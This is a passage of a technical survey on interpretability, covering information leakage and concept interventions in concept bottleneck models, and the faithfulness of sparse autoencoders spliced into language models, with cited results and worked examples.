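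A control could distinguish badly scaled units from a random projection. An experimenter could use a few labelled images to adjust each unit's scale and cut-off separately, then apply the fixed rule again. This would repair a unit that detects red on the wrong scale, but it couldn't undo a random projection, because that requires combining several units. Bad scaling can still mislead readers, who may take 0.3 to mean "probably not red", but it is much easier to fix than a unit that doesn't detect red at all.

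A fixed rule can also magnify small errors, because one wrong concept may change the answer. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built synthetic benchmarks for concept bottleneck models, where they control the concepts and the rule that links them to the label. In one benchmark, the model must decide whether a Sudoku board is valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. An ordinary concept bottleneck got 97.5% of these concepts right, but it got at least one wrong on about a quarter of the boards. On smaller, blurrier images, it got 92.3% of the concepts right and at least one wrong on 59% of the boards.

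### Correct concepts that carry extra information

The fixed rule can also miss leaked information. Suppose the "yellow belly" unit outputs 0.91 or 0.93 when the belly is yellow and 0.11 or 0.13 when it isn't. It uses the lower value of each pair for species with an odd number in the alphabetical list and the higher value for the rest. Seven more units can encode the remaining binary digits of the species' number in the same way. Every concept is still correct after rounding, so a rule that rounds the values works perfectly, but the trained task predictor can identify the species from the second decimal place.

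This is leakage, and it can be worse in a model whose concepts are more accurate. Schmalwasser and colleagues calculated a published leakage score, where lower is better, for their trained task predictors. The concepts learned from task images were all correct but had a score of 0.56, compared with 0.41 for those learned from abstract patterns.

Almudévar and colleagues trace leakage to the training objective. Ordinary training increases I(z; c), the information that a unit's value z contains about its concept c, but it has no term that reduces I(z; x | c), the information that z contains about the image x beyond the concept.

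They tested this by leaving some properties of the image out of the concept list and measuring how much of the uncertainty about those properties the units removed, beyond what the true concepts revealed. On Shapes3D, where the task was to name an object's shape, an ordinary concept bottleneck removed 18% of the uncertainty about floor and wall colour and 21% of the uncertainty about orientation, which the experimenters had chosen because it was irrelevant to the task. A standard network removed 46% and 43%, respectively. The concept training therefore discarded some of the extra information but left a good deal, including information the task didn't need. On the bird photographs, the concept bottleneck and the standard network both removed 3.8%.

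Concept values can also carry information about one another. Debole and colleagues give the example of a "bangs" unit in a face classifier that partly encodes hair colour. Real attributes are correlated, so some overlap is legitimate, and a measure of leakage has to subtract the information the true concepts share.

### Three measures of leakage

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* defines two measures, one for each kind of extra information. Write c for a concept's true value, ĉ for the predicted value, y for the label and H for uncertainty. Concept-task leakage is

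CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

the extra information that the predicted value has about the label, as a share of all the uncertainty about the label. Inter-concept leakage is

ICL = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ) H(ĉⱼ))),

the extra information that two predicted values have about each other.

Suppose there are four equally common species, two of them with yellow bellies. Identifying the species takes 2 bits, and the true concept provides 1. If the unit outputs 0.91 and 0.93 for the two yellow-bellied species and 0.11 and 0.13 for the others, its value identifies the species and provides both bits. Concept-task leakage is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

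For the third measure, Kalampalikis and colleagues define leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best that any predictor could achieve from the true concepts. With the eight clothing concepts from their experiments, that limit is 60%, so a model without a side channel that reached 75% would have 15 percentage points of leakage. They make an exception for models with a side channel, which can legitimately exceed the limit. The measure cannot detect leakage when the concepts fully determine the answer, because the limit is then 100%.

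None of the three shows whether a unit carries the right information. In the original binary-code classifier, the "yellow belly" unit is 1 for odd-numbered species and 0 for the rest, which provides 1 bit about the species. If half of the species have yellow bellies, the true concept also provides 1 bit, so concept-task leakage is zero even though the unit is completely mislabelled. The score means little unless the concepts are also accurate.

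Debole and colleagues found a similar combination in practice. Their leakage score compares linear classifiers trained on predicted and true concepts, starting with the concepts least related to the label. They warn that a model with poor predictions tends to get a low leakage score simply because its concepts contain little information about the label. They measured concept accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a unit scores an image with the concept higher than one without it. The task on Shapes3D was to detect a red pill-shaped object.

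| Source of concept labels | Task score (F1) | Concept AUC | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The model with CLIP's labels performs the task almost as well as the one with true labels, although its concepts are poor. Many of its units apparently rank images the wrong way round, since even random scores would normally have an AUC of 0.5. A trained task predictor can correct a reversed ranking with a negative weight. The model with Grounding DINO's labels has the lowest leakage and the worst concepts, but it performs the task badly, so meaningless concepts don't guarantee high accuracy.

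### Low leakage in a model that doesn't use its concepts

In a second benchmark from Skirzyński and colleagues, models sort pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. One of the models is energy-based, meaning it learns to score how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together. It encodes each image once and uses that encoding both to detect the concepts and, unless someone corrects a concept, to predict the label. The concept values therefore have no effect on the answer in the full run.

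In one training run of each design, the energy-based model had by far the lowest leakage:

| Model | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based model | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

Skirzyński and colleagues attribute the near-zero leakage scores to the model predicting the label directly from the image, so the concept values don't have to carry any extra information about the label. Someone who compared the models only on leakage would choose the one model in the table whose answers don't depend on its concepts.

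A path comparison would reveal the problem with this model, since closing the concept route changes none of its normal answers. Skirzyński and colleagues ran nearly the opposite test, making the model predict the label from its own concept values, rounded to yes or no. On the robots chosen for the test, accuracy fell by 6.0 points with the same concepts as in the table, and by 44.5 points when the concept labels came from CLIP. By contrast, the classifier with information in its second decimal place has no side channel and passes the path comparison perfectly, but it has high leakage.

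### What the remedies cost

Rounding each concept to yes or no before it reaches the task predictor removes the extra decimal places. Researchers call rounded concepts "hard" and unrounded ones "soft". Almudévar and colleagues compared soft concepts with two hard designs, one that predicts the concepts in sequence and one that models the correlations between them.

They also tested their own remedy, which adds the missing term to the training objective. For a yes-or-no concept, it gives each unit a target of 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and penalises the squared distance from that target. Variation in a unit's value among images with the same concept value therefore adds to the penalty. The table shows task accuracy.

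| | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 100% | 100% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Soft concepts | 99.9% | 100% | 73.8% | 77.6% |
| Hard concepts, in sequence | 24.2% | 29.7% | 68.9% | 75.5% |
| Hard concepts, correlated | 24.2% | 29.7% | 62.3% | 73.5% |
| Weak penalty | 92.7% | 100% | 72.4% | 78.3% |
| Strong penalty | 24.9% | 30.1% | 70.5% | 73.5% |

MPI3D consists of pictures of a robot arm holding an object, and the task is again to name the object's shape. The concepts describe other properties, which reveal little about shape, so they can support an accuracy of only roughly 24%. The 99.9% accuracy with soft concepts came mostly from leakage. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the drop shouldn't count against the remedies, and that seems right for MPI3D. On the birds, whose concepts are much more informative, hard concepts lowered task accuracy by two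 to four points. The strong penalty also lowered it by about four points, but reduced concept accuracy only from 96.3% to 95.8%.

The weak penalty on Shapes3D shows that one leakage measure can miss leakage that another detects. It cut the units' information about floor and wall colour from 18% to 2.5% of the uncertainty, but accuracy stayed at 100%. Results with hard concepts and with the strong penalty suggest that the concepts can support an accuracy of only about 30%. The units must still have carried information about the shape itself, which wasn't among the hidden properties in the test.

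Rounding alone isn't enough either, because the original binary code consists entirely of yes-or-no values, which rounding doesn't change. Preventing such codes also requires training the concept predictor without any influence from the task error. Debot and Marra took both precautions in their side-channel experiments.

Models trained with soft concept values can lose a lot of accuracy if those values are rounded afterwards. Skirzyński and colleagues replaced concept outputs with the model's own yes-or-no answers, which changed only the form in which the task predictor received each concept. On the robots they selected, with concepts taken from the true labelling rule, concept embedding models lost 16.4 points. The ordinary concept bottleneck lost nothing, because its task predictor had learned from yes-or-no labels. A concept bottleneck with labels from CLIP lost 11.3 points.

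They attribute the losses with automated labels to leakage. Part of the loss in the CLIP-labelled bottleneck could come from scale, since the test moved each score to the 5th or 95th percentile of that unit's training scores. A task predictor that normally receives moderate values may perform poorly when it receives several extreme ones at once, even if the moderate values contained no hidden information.

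*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* penalises concept-task leakage directly. The usual estimate of leakage sorts concept values into bins, which gives no gradient for training, so the paper uses smooth estimates of their distribution. The penalty is the squared difference between the task information carried by a unit and by its true concept, so it also applies when the unit carries less. On news articles with images, with four categories and 195 concepts, the penalty lowered average leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell from 98.18% to 97.97%.

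The full system also has a more flexible task predictor. On 15 bird species, it reached 79.3% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for independent training and 91.3% for a network without a bottleneck. So even with the penalty, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 12 points. The full system had slightly lower measured leakage than independent training (0.026 against 0.032) but higher concept error (0.200 against 0.121).

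Averaging leakage per concept can also understate the total. On the news articles, the full system's concept-task leakage averaged 0.005 per concept. If the extra information in the 195 concepts didn't overlap, it could add up to 195 × 0.005 = 0.975, or nearly everything needed to identify the category. Measuring the information in all the concept values together would show whether this happens, but that is much harder than measuring one value at a time.

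## Editing concepts, and the dispute over leakage

Another check is to edit the concepts in the bottleneck. If the bird classifier marks "yellow belly" as present, an experimenter can set it to absent, leave everything else alone, and see whether the answer changes to a similar species without a yellow belly. This tests both whether the classifier relies on the concept and whether the concept means what its label says. The classifier with the binary code passes every comparison of routes but would fail this test, because setting its "yellow belly" unit from 1 to 0 changes the answer from species number 57 to species number 56, whatever the two birds look like.

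Koh and colleagues introduced such edits, called interventions, for their 2020 models, mostly to correct mistakes. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an imaging artefact can change that value and get a new arthritis grade. For the X-rays, they replaced the predicted value with the true one. For the birds, the task predictor of a sequential or joint model takes unbounded scores as input, so they used the 95th percentile of a unit's training scores for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". They edited related concepts together, since someone who looks at a wing can give its colour in a single answer, and they left a concept unchanged if the photograph didn't show that part of the bird.

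### Intervention curves

An intervention curve plots accuracy against the number of concepts corrected. The experimenter chooses an order, corrects the first concept on every test input and recomputes the answers, then corrects the first two, and so on. The left end of the curve is the accuracy of the full run, with no concepts corrected. At the right end, every concept has its true value, so if the model has no side channel, that point is the task predictor's accuracy on true concepts.

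On the X-rays, correcting two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 grades to about 0.3. The independently trained model did best once all ten concepts were correct, but slightly worse than the other bottleneck models with no corrections, which fits its training on true concept values. A joint model trained with little weight on the concepts got slightly worse when its concepts were corrected.

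A rising curve suggests that the answer depends on the concept values in roughly the way their labels imply. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the side channel may be producing the answers, the concept values may already have been right, or the concepts may have little to do with the task. A falling curve suggests that the task predictor was using something in the uncorrected values that the corrections removed.

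*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) treats a poor response to corrections as certain proof of leakage, and a good response as weak evidence against it. The first claim seems too strong. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) points out that correcting one of several related concepts can create a combination absent from the training data, which can make predictions worse even when the concepts are complete. A poor response may also occur because the inserted values are on the wrong scale. Koh and colleagues trained a joint model whose task predictor took probabilities instead of unbounded scores as input. Its error rate before any corrections was higher (22.4% against 19.9%), but it responded better to corrections.

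The curves for the bird photographs are also inflated, because each species has a single set of "true" concept values and every correction therefore gives the model part of the answer. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear classifier given all 112 true values names every species correctly, while the paper's ordinary network gets 68.6% right from the photographs. A rise in accuracy on this dataset shows that the model uses the values people supply, but it is much weaker evidence of how much a real birdwatcher's corrections would help.

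### A correct edit that makes the answer worse

Suppose a model has one concept, "black wings", and must tell three species apart.

| Species | Black wings? | Score from the concept predictor | Scores the task predictor assigns to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuckoo | no | 0.1 | below 0.25 |
| Raven | yes | 0.4 | 0.25 to 0.65 |
| Crow | yes | 0.9 | above 0.65 |

Before any edits, the model identifies every photograph correctly. A birdwatcher looking at a raven sees a score of 0.4 for black wings, reads it as "probably not black", and correctly changes it to 1. The model's answer then switches from "raven" to "crow". If the three species are equally common, correcting every photograph lowers accuracy from 100% to 67%, the most that wing colour alone allows, because the edits remove the leaked information that accounted for the rest.

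Parisini and colleagues, who introduced the two leakage scores described earlier, found the same effect in trained models. They compared pairs of models on three synthetic datasets, and the two models in each pair differed in concept accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The shortfall in the table is how far a model with every concept corrected falls below a task predictor trained on true concepts.

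| Dataset | Task accuracy, less leaky and leakier model | Shortfall, less leaky | Shortfall, leakier |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 99.0%, 99.1% | 0 points | 30.1 points |
| dSprites | 96.5%, 96.5% | 0 points | 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes | 100%, 100% | 0 points | 67.4 points |

Anyone choosing between these models on task and concept accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either one.

### Edits to a model with a side channel

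Koh and colleagues warned that a side channel makes it impossible to edit one concept cleanly, because the channel may carry its own version of that concept. Suppose a model answers "crow" when

2 × (black wings) + 5 × (side-channel neuron) − 3

is above zero, and the neuron also detects black wings. In a dark photograph of a crow, both values are 0 and the total is −3. Correcting the concept raises the total to −1, so the answer stays wrong. If the neuron had changed too, the total would have been 4.

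A fixed side channel can also make a correction increase the error, as Verghese and colleagues prove with a construction like this one. The wing value is 1 for black wings, the tail value is 1 for a long tail, and each is otherwise 0. The right answer is the wing value plus three times the tail value, and only wing colour is a concept. The side channel is 1 if the tail value differs from the predicted wing value and 0 if they match, so the task predictor needs both numbers to work out the tail. For a bird with black wings and a long tail, the right answer is 4. The concept predictor wrongly outputs 0 for the wings, so the side channel is 1. The task predictor correctly infers a long tail and answers 3, which is off by 1. If someone then corrects the wing value to 1, the side channel stays at 1, so the task predictor infers a short tail and answers 1, which is off by 3.

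The opposite mistake is to take a good response to edits as evidence that the model doesn't use its side channel. An edit leaves that channel open, so it can't measure how much the model uses it. In the earlier example of matching belly and wing colours, changing the belly colour in the bottleneck changes the answer exactly as the label predicts, but the model still needs the wing colour from its side channel. Skirzyński and colleagues' energy-based model is an extreme case, because it uses its concept values only after an edit. Debot and Marra argue more generally that encouraging a model to use its concepts is a weaker requirement than limiting its use of the side channel.

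### Letting an edit spread

Marcou and colleagues' model, the residual stochastic concept bottleneck, updates the side channel when someone edits a concept. For each input it predicts a joint normal distribution over the concept scores and the side-channel scores, including how they vary together. After an edit, the side channel's new average is

μᵣ + Σᵣ꜀ Σ꜀꜀⁻¹ (edited concepts − μ꜀),

where μᵣ and μ꜀ are the predicted averages for the side channel and the concepts, Σᵣ꜀ is the covariance between the two, and Σ꜀꜀ is the covariance among the concepts. With one concept and one side-channel neuron, the neuron moves by the covariance divided by the concept's variance, times the size of the edit. If the covariance is 1, the variance is 2 and the edit raises the concept score by 4, the neuron rises by 2. If the covariance is 0, it stays where it was.

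They tested the model on two datasets, keeping only 22 of 112 concepts for the birds and 9 of 85 for photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The table gives task accuracy before any edits.

| | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier given true concept values | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Yes-or-no concepts only | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic model without a side channel | 49.0% | 68.4% |
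| Concept embedding model | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic model | 68.2% | 91.8% |

Correcting all 22 bird concepts raised the new model's accuracy above 90%. This is a strong response to edits, but a linear classifier can't reach that accuracy from those 22 values alone. Marcou and colleagues' task predictor is linear, so the corrected model was still using its side channel.

The contribution of spreading is less clear. Training also penalizes the model for wrong answers when every concept is set to its true value. Without that penalty, a model with 500 side-channel values had an almost flat intervention curve, even though edits could spread to all of them. With it, the curve rose steeply for both 20 and 500 values. The main experiments don't include an otherwise identical model whose side channel stays fixed during edits, which would isolate the effect of spreading. Marcou and colleagues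 also acknowledge that spreading does little when the covariance for a single input is weak, which can happen even if the concept and the side channel rise and fall together across photographs.

### The case against any leakage

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the concepts describes this, so the model may learn during training to encode signs of spread in the tumour-grade score. A doctor reading the concepts can't see what the recommendation is based on. If the doctor corrects the grade, the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

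Leakage can also make a set of concepts look informative when it isn't, as it did with the MPI3D pictures. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) gives a more extreme case, with datasets built so that the concepts reveal nothing about the answer. Models still classified the examples accurately from unrounded concept scores, but were only about 50% accurate with rounded ones.

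Almudévar and colleagues corrected concepts in models trained with and without their penalty on extra information. On datasets with informative concepts, ordinary concept bottlenecks could make more mistakes after many corrections, while models trained with the penalty improved. Models trained with a stronger penalty gained more from correcting a large share of the concepts.

### The case for some leakage

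Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that real concept sets are almost always incomplete, and that people won't use a model that gives up a lot of accuracy. He counts information in a side channel as leakage too, and calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means that the extra information R supplies what the input X reveals about the answer Y beyond the concepts C:

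I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

Localisation means that each concept's contribution to the answer is in the part of the model that an edit changes. He encourages both by adding a loss that penalises wrong answers when all concepts are correct. Marcou and colleagues later adapted this loss.

His main example uses 22 bird concepts and a side channel of 500 unlabelled values. He compares it with an independently trained bottleneck that has almost no leakage.

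| | With side channel | Independent training |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy before edits | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept AUC | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The model with the side channel also responded better to corrections. Without the extra loss, several leaky designs hardly responded on this task, so the improvement came from the training. The extra loss even worked on an ordinary network with no concept training. Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 of its neurons and set them to the true concept values whenever he computed the extra loss. The neurons learned to detect their concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%, where chance is 50%.

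The bird result is weaker evidence of missing concepts than the animal result. In Marcou and colleagues' version of the bird task, the true values of 22 concepts were enough for 84.9% accuracy, well above what any of their models reached before edits. Much of the gap must therefore come from mistakes in predicting the concepts, which a side channel can help overcome. On the animal dataset, a linear classifier given the true values of nine concepts can reach only 76.2%, while models with extra information reach about 92%.

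Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that his leaky model uses concepts much as the independent one does. For each species, he listed the concepts with the five largest weights in each model's task predictor. The two lists shared 4.31 concepts on average, compared with 4.45 for two independent models trained from different random starts and 2.01 for a leaky model without the extra loss. The largest weights therefore mostly belong to the same concepts, but 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. They must matter here, because the leaky model is 26 points more accurate than the independent one with concepts of nearly the same quality. If closing the side channel brought accuracy down to the independent model's level, at least 26% of the answers would change.

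### Harm from partial corrections

Four months later, Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, showed that his two conditions don't make edits safe. In their wing-and-tail construction, localisation holds exactly and sufficiency can hold arbitrarily closely, yet correcting the concept can increase the average error by any amount. The June paper had already acknowledged that the conditions weren't enough alone, because the response to edits also depends on the task predictor. The October paper adds that training on fully corrected concepts doesn't fully solve the problem either, because few users will check hundreds of concepts. Most will stop partway, at a combination of values that the extra loss didn't cover.

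To measure this, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and trained three models with side channels on each set. They corrected the concepts in 512 random orders and recorded the change in average task loss, where a positive number means the corrections did harm.

| Training | Change after all corrections | Worst increase partway | Orders with harm partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra loss | +0.0198 | – | – |
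| Loss on fully corrected concepts | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
| The same, plus a penalty on harmful steps | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

The added penalty applies whenever correcting one more concept raises the loss. It can change the side channel and the task predictor but not the concept predictions, so the model can't reduce the penalty by distorting its concepts. Accuracy before edits stayed at about 78% in all three groups.

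An order counts towards the 91.2% if the loss rises above its starting level at any point, however slightly, so the figure sounds worse than it is. On average, the largest increase in loss was about a quarter of the harm that full correction did without either loss. But these figures are averages over many photographs, and an order that is harmless on average can still make the answer wrong for a particular bird. Harm was also more common when the concepts left out more of what the task required, which is when Espinosa Zarlenga recommends leakage.

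### Explanation or correction

The two sides agree on most of the facts. Leakage can ruin edits, suitable training can largely prevent this, and incomplete concepts reduce accuracy. They disagree about what the bottleneck is for.

If the bottleneck's purpose is correction, people need a model that starts out accurate and improves when they supply true concept values. Espinosa Zarlenga compares this to a radiologist giving the model a hint, such as the presence of bone spurs, before it reads the X-ray. In his view, a side channel is acceptable as long as the hints help. The evidence against his position is that partial corrections can do harm, though better training may reduce that harm further.

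If the bottleneck's purpose is explanation, the answer has to follow from the concepts shown, and a rising intervention curve doesn't establish that. Espinosa Zarlenga responds that a partial explanation is still useful, and that with incomplete concepts even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. The second claim confuses the model's answer with the right answer. Incomplete concepts can't fully account for the right answer, but in a model without leakage they do account for the model's answer, including its mistakes. In the biopsy example, the doctor could see that a model without leakage had ignored the spread of the cancer, but couldn't tell whether a leaky model had.

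Some proposals fall between the two positions. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts well-controlled leakage of task information when the concepts are incomplete, but always rejects leakage between concepts. Almudévar and colleagues suggest, as future work, adding one variable for task information that the concepts lack, so that the labelled units can stay free of leakage. This variable would resemble the side channel in Espinosa Zarlenga's main example. Because it would hold the extra information separately, an experimenter could block it and count how many answers change.

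## Sparse autoencoders inserted into a trained language model

Splicing means running a language model on a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations. It is the usual way to check how much of the model's behaviour the autoencoder's features preserve.

### From activations to features and back

At one layer of GPT-2 small, the activations for a single token are 768 numbers. An autoencoder for that layer might have 16,384 features, with about 32 active on a typical token. Each feature has a direction, which is also a list of 768 numbers. In the design from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), the encoder scores every feature, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

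z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x denotes the original activations, z the feature values, x̂ the reconstruction and b a learned constant. W_enc is the encoder's matrix, and the columns of W_dec are the feature directions.

In a small example, the activations are two numbers, (3.1, 3.9), b is zero, and the four features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The encoder scores each feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the products, which gives 3.1, 3.9, 4.98 and 0.14. If k is 1, only the third feature is kept, and the decoder outputs 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (2.99, 3.98). The reconstruction error is about (0.11, −0.08). A person would read this activation as "feature three, strongly active", which leaves out the small error.

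### Splicing and the fraction of loss recovered

In a splice, the autoencoder's reconstructions replace the chosen layer's activations at every token position, and the later layers run with their usual weights. At each position, the experimenter records the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The loss is the average of −log(probability), so lower is better.

Say the loss is 3.0 in the full run and 3.3 in the spliced run. The rise of 0.3 means that the typical probability of the right token (the geometric mean) falls from about 5.0% to 3.7%. To put such rises on a common scale, researchers add a third run that replaces the activations with zeros, and compute

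loss recovered = (zero-ablated loss − spliced loss) / (zero-ablated loss − clean loss),

where the clean loss is that of the full run. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes this score as a measure of the autoencoder's faithfulness to the original model. If the zero-ablated loss is 12, the score is (12 − 3.3) / (12 − 3.0) = 96.7%.

Replacing the activations with zeros sets a very low floor in this example. The model does worse than one that ignores the text and gives equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens, which would have a loss of 10.8. If the experimenter uses the average activation instead and the loss is 6, the same autoencoder scores (6 − 3.3) / (6 − 3.0) = 90%. The unrecovered share of the loss triples, from 3.3% to 10%, although the autoencoder's reconstructions are the same.

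Gao and colleagues objected to the zero floor because even a very poor account of the model's behaviour can score highly against it. Their largest autoencoder, with 16 million features, recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure. They preferred to estimate how much compute it would take to train a language model with the same loss as the spliced one, which was about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The two figures are compatible because loss falls slowly as training compute increases. If ten times the compute lowers a model's loss from 3.3 to 3.0, a splice that raises it back to 3.3 gives the model the same loss as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

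The compute measure makes a small rise in loss easier to judge, but it requires knowing how loss falls with compute for that family of models. Papers from 2025 and 2026 still commonly report loss recovered, with different baselines for a score of 0. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses the average activation over the dataset, so a reconstruction that scores 0 does no better than that average. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the average over each batch and argues that this is a stricter test because an average already contains the most common features.

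*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) keeps the zero floor. The paper proposes autoencoders that need less storage, but the figures below are for the ordinary autoencoders used as a comparison, each with 64 active features. Relative error is the length of the reconstruction error divided by the length of the original activations.

| Language model and layer | Relative error | Loss recovered |
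|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 0.34 | 94.7% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0.33 | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 12 | 0.50 | 95.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 12 | 0.49 | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 24 | 0.59 | 93.6% |

The autoencoder with the best score has an error with about half the norm of the activations. Either the later layers of Qwen2.5-3B make little use of what the reconstruction misses, or replacing the activations with zeros does so much damage that the autoencoder's own damage barely lowers the score. The score alone can't distinguish these explanations. At another layer of Pythia-70M, the same kind of autoencoder scored below zero, which means its reconstructions did more harm than zeros.

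Scores can also exceed 100%. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports 103% with 64 active features, because the spliced model's loss was 0.20 lower than the original's. The method chooses layers using the next token as its target, and the paper raises the concern that this leaks the right answer into the reconstruction. *Prisma* (2025) had already found such an effect in several layers of the image models CLIP and DINO, although *ScopeSAE* says that, to its knowledge, no earlier work on sparse autoencoders had reported one. *Prisma* suggests that the autoencoders may remove noise from the activations.

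The highest score in these papers, 103%, is not the best evidence of faithfulness. It means the spliced model predicts text better than the original, so the two models' predictions must differ. Like *AnyBottle*'s gain over its teacher, this difference is a defect in an explanation of the original, and it would raise the KL divergence between the two models' outputs.

### The reconstruction error as a side channel

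When the reconstruction error is the side channel, an experimenter can block either route by replacing its content with an average. The losses below are invented and continue the example above.

| Run | What the later layers receive | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full | reconstruction + error | 3.0 |
| Spliced | reconstruction | 3.3 |
| Error-only | average reconstruction + error | 5.0 |
| Baseline | average activation | 6.0 |

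Starting from the baseline, the reconstruction alone lowers the loss by 2.7 and the error alone lowers it by 1.0. Together they lower it by only 3.0, so either one can provide 0.7 of the improvement. The usual report of a splice would include only the 0.3 rise in loss, which is the improvement the error adds once the reconstruction is in place. It would omit that the error by itself contains a third of the useful information.

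*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports an experiment close to an error-only run on a real model. The experimenters studied subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are", and treated each feature and each error as a separate part of the network. Fewer than 100 parts accounted for most of the model's performance. Removing a few of the features among them eliminated that performance, even with every error left in place, so the errors weren't enough to produce the answer for this task. But agreement is a simple grammatical choice, and the errors may matter more where the features are less complete.

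Many studies of features leave the reconstruction error in. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, for instance, adds it back after decoding, so the model behaves normally until an experimenter changes a feature. This setup is good for measuring what one feature does, but it can't show that the features are sufficient, as with Steerling-8B's residual.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations. A linear function of the activations predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder, so the error is not just random noise. Another linear function predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Larger autoencoders had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

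The linearly predictable part probably includes features that the autoencoder hasn't learned yet, since this part shrinks as autoencoders grow. The unpredictable part stayed roughly constant at the middle layers when the number of active features was fixed. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part, the one for the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well and found features that were harder to interpret. Both parts raised the spliced loss in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part isn't harmless noise. If these trends continue, larger autoencoders will reduce this side channel but not eliminate it.

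An earlier finding suggested that these errors were unusually damaging, because inserting a reconstruction raised the loss more than moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. According to Engels and colleagues, the gap disappeared when follow-up work used a more realistic direction for comparison, the difference between two real activations. Later layers may be insensitive to most random directions, which real activations seldom vary along. As with the choice of replacement values, the conclusion depended on what the experimenters put in place of the original activations.

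### When the loss survives and the task doesn't

Loss averages over every token, including many that are easy to predict, but a task may depend on a few hard ones. *Line of Sight* (2025) found an extreme case in a language model that also takes images. The loss recovered was fairly competitive with results for text-only models. Splicing reconstructions into the image tokens alone slightly reduced accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks, but when every token was spliced, accuracy dropped almost to chance and the model stopped giving coherent answers.

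The paper's likely explanation is that the autoencoders had trained mostly on image captions with simple instructions, while the benchmarks used complex multiple-choice questions. The experimenters had measured the loss on text similar to the training data. A loss-recovered score therefore applies to the kind of text used to compute it, and an autoencoder that scores well on captions may lack the features needed for multiple-choice questions.

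Performance on a task can also remain close to the original. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) inserted an autoencoder into ESM2, a protein language model. A second model, ESMFold, uses ESM2's activations to predict a protein's shape. The typical distance between predicted and true atom positions was 2.9 ångströms with the original activations from one layer, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 15.1 with the activations removed. Calculated in the same way as loss recovered, the share of performance recovered is (15.1 − 3.2) / (15.1 − 2.9), or about 98%.

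In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026), Deshpande explains one way loss and task performance can diverge, by distinguishing information that a newly fitted linear probe can recover from information that the model's own later layers can use. For example, suppose a layer has two activations, a = 3 and b = 1, and the frozen layer after it computes a − b = 2. If a reconstruction outputs (−b, a) = (−1, 3), the frozen layer subtracts the second number from the first and gets −4. All the information is still there, and a new probe could get the right answer by adding the two numbers, but the frozen layer can't change how it combines them.

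Deshpande trained autoencoders with an added penalty for disagreement between the predictions of two probes. For a batch of activations, one probe learns to predict a set of target values from the originals, and the other learns to predict the same values from the reconstructions. Deshpande kept the ordinary squared error in the objective because a rotated reconstruction like the one above would otherwise incur no penalty. The targets were random, so the training favoured no particular concept.

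The main experiment compared three pairs of autoencoders on GPT-2 small, with and without the penalty, each trained on 100 million tokens.

| Measure | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between refitted probes | 10.6% to 11.4% lower |
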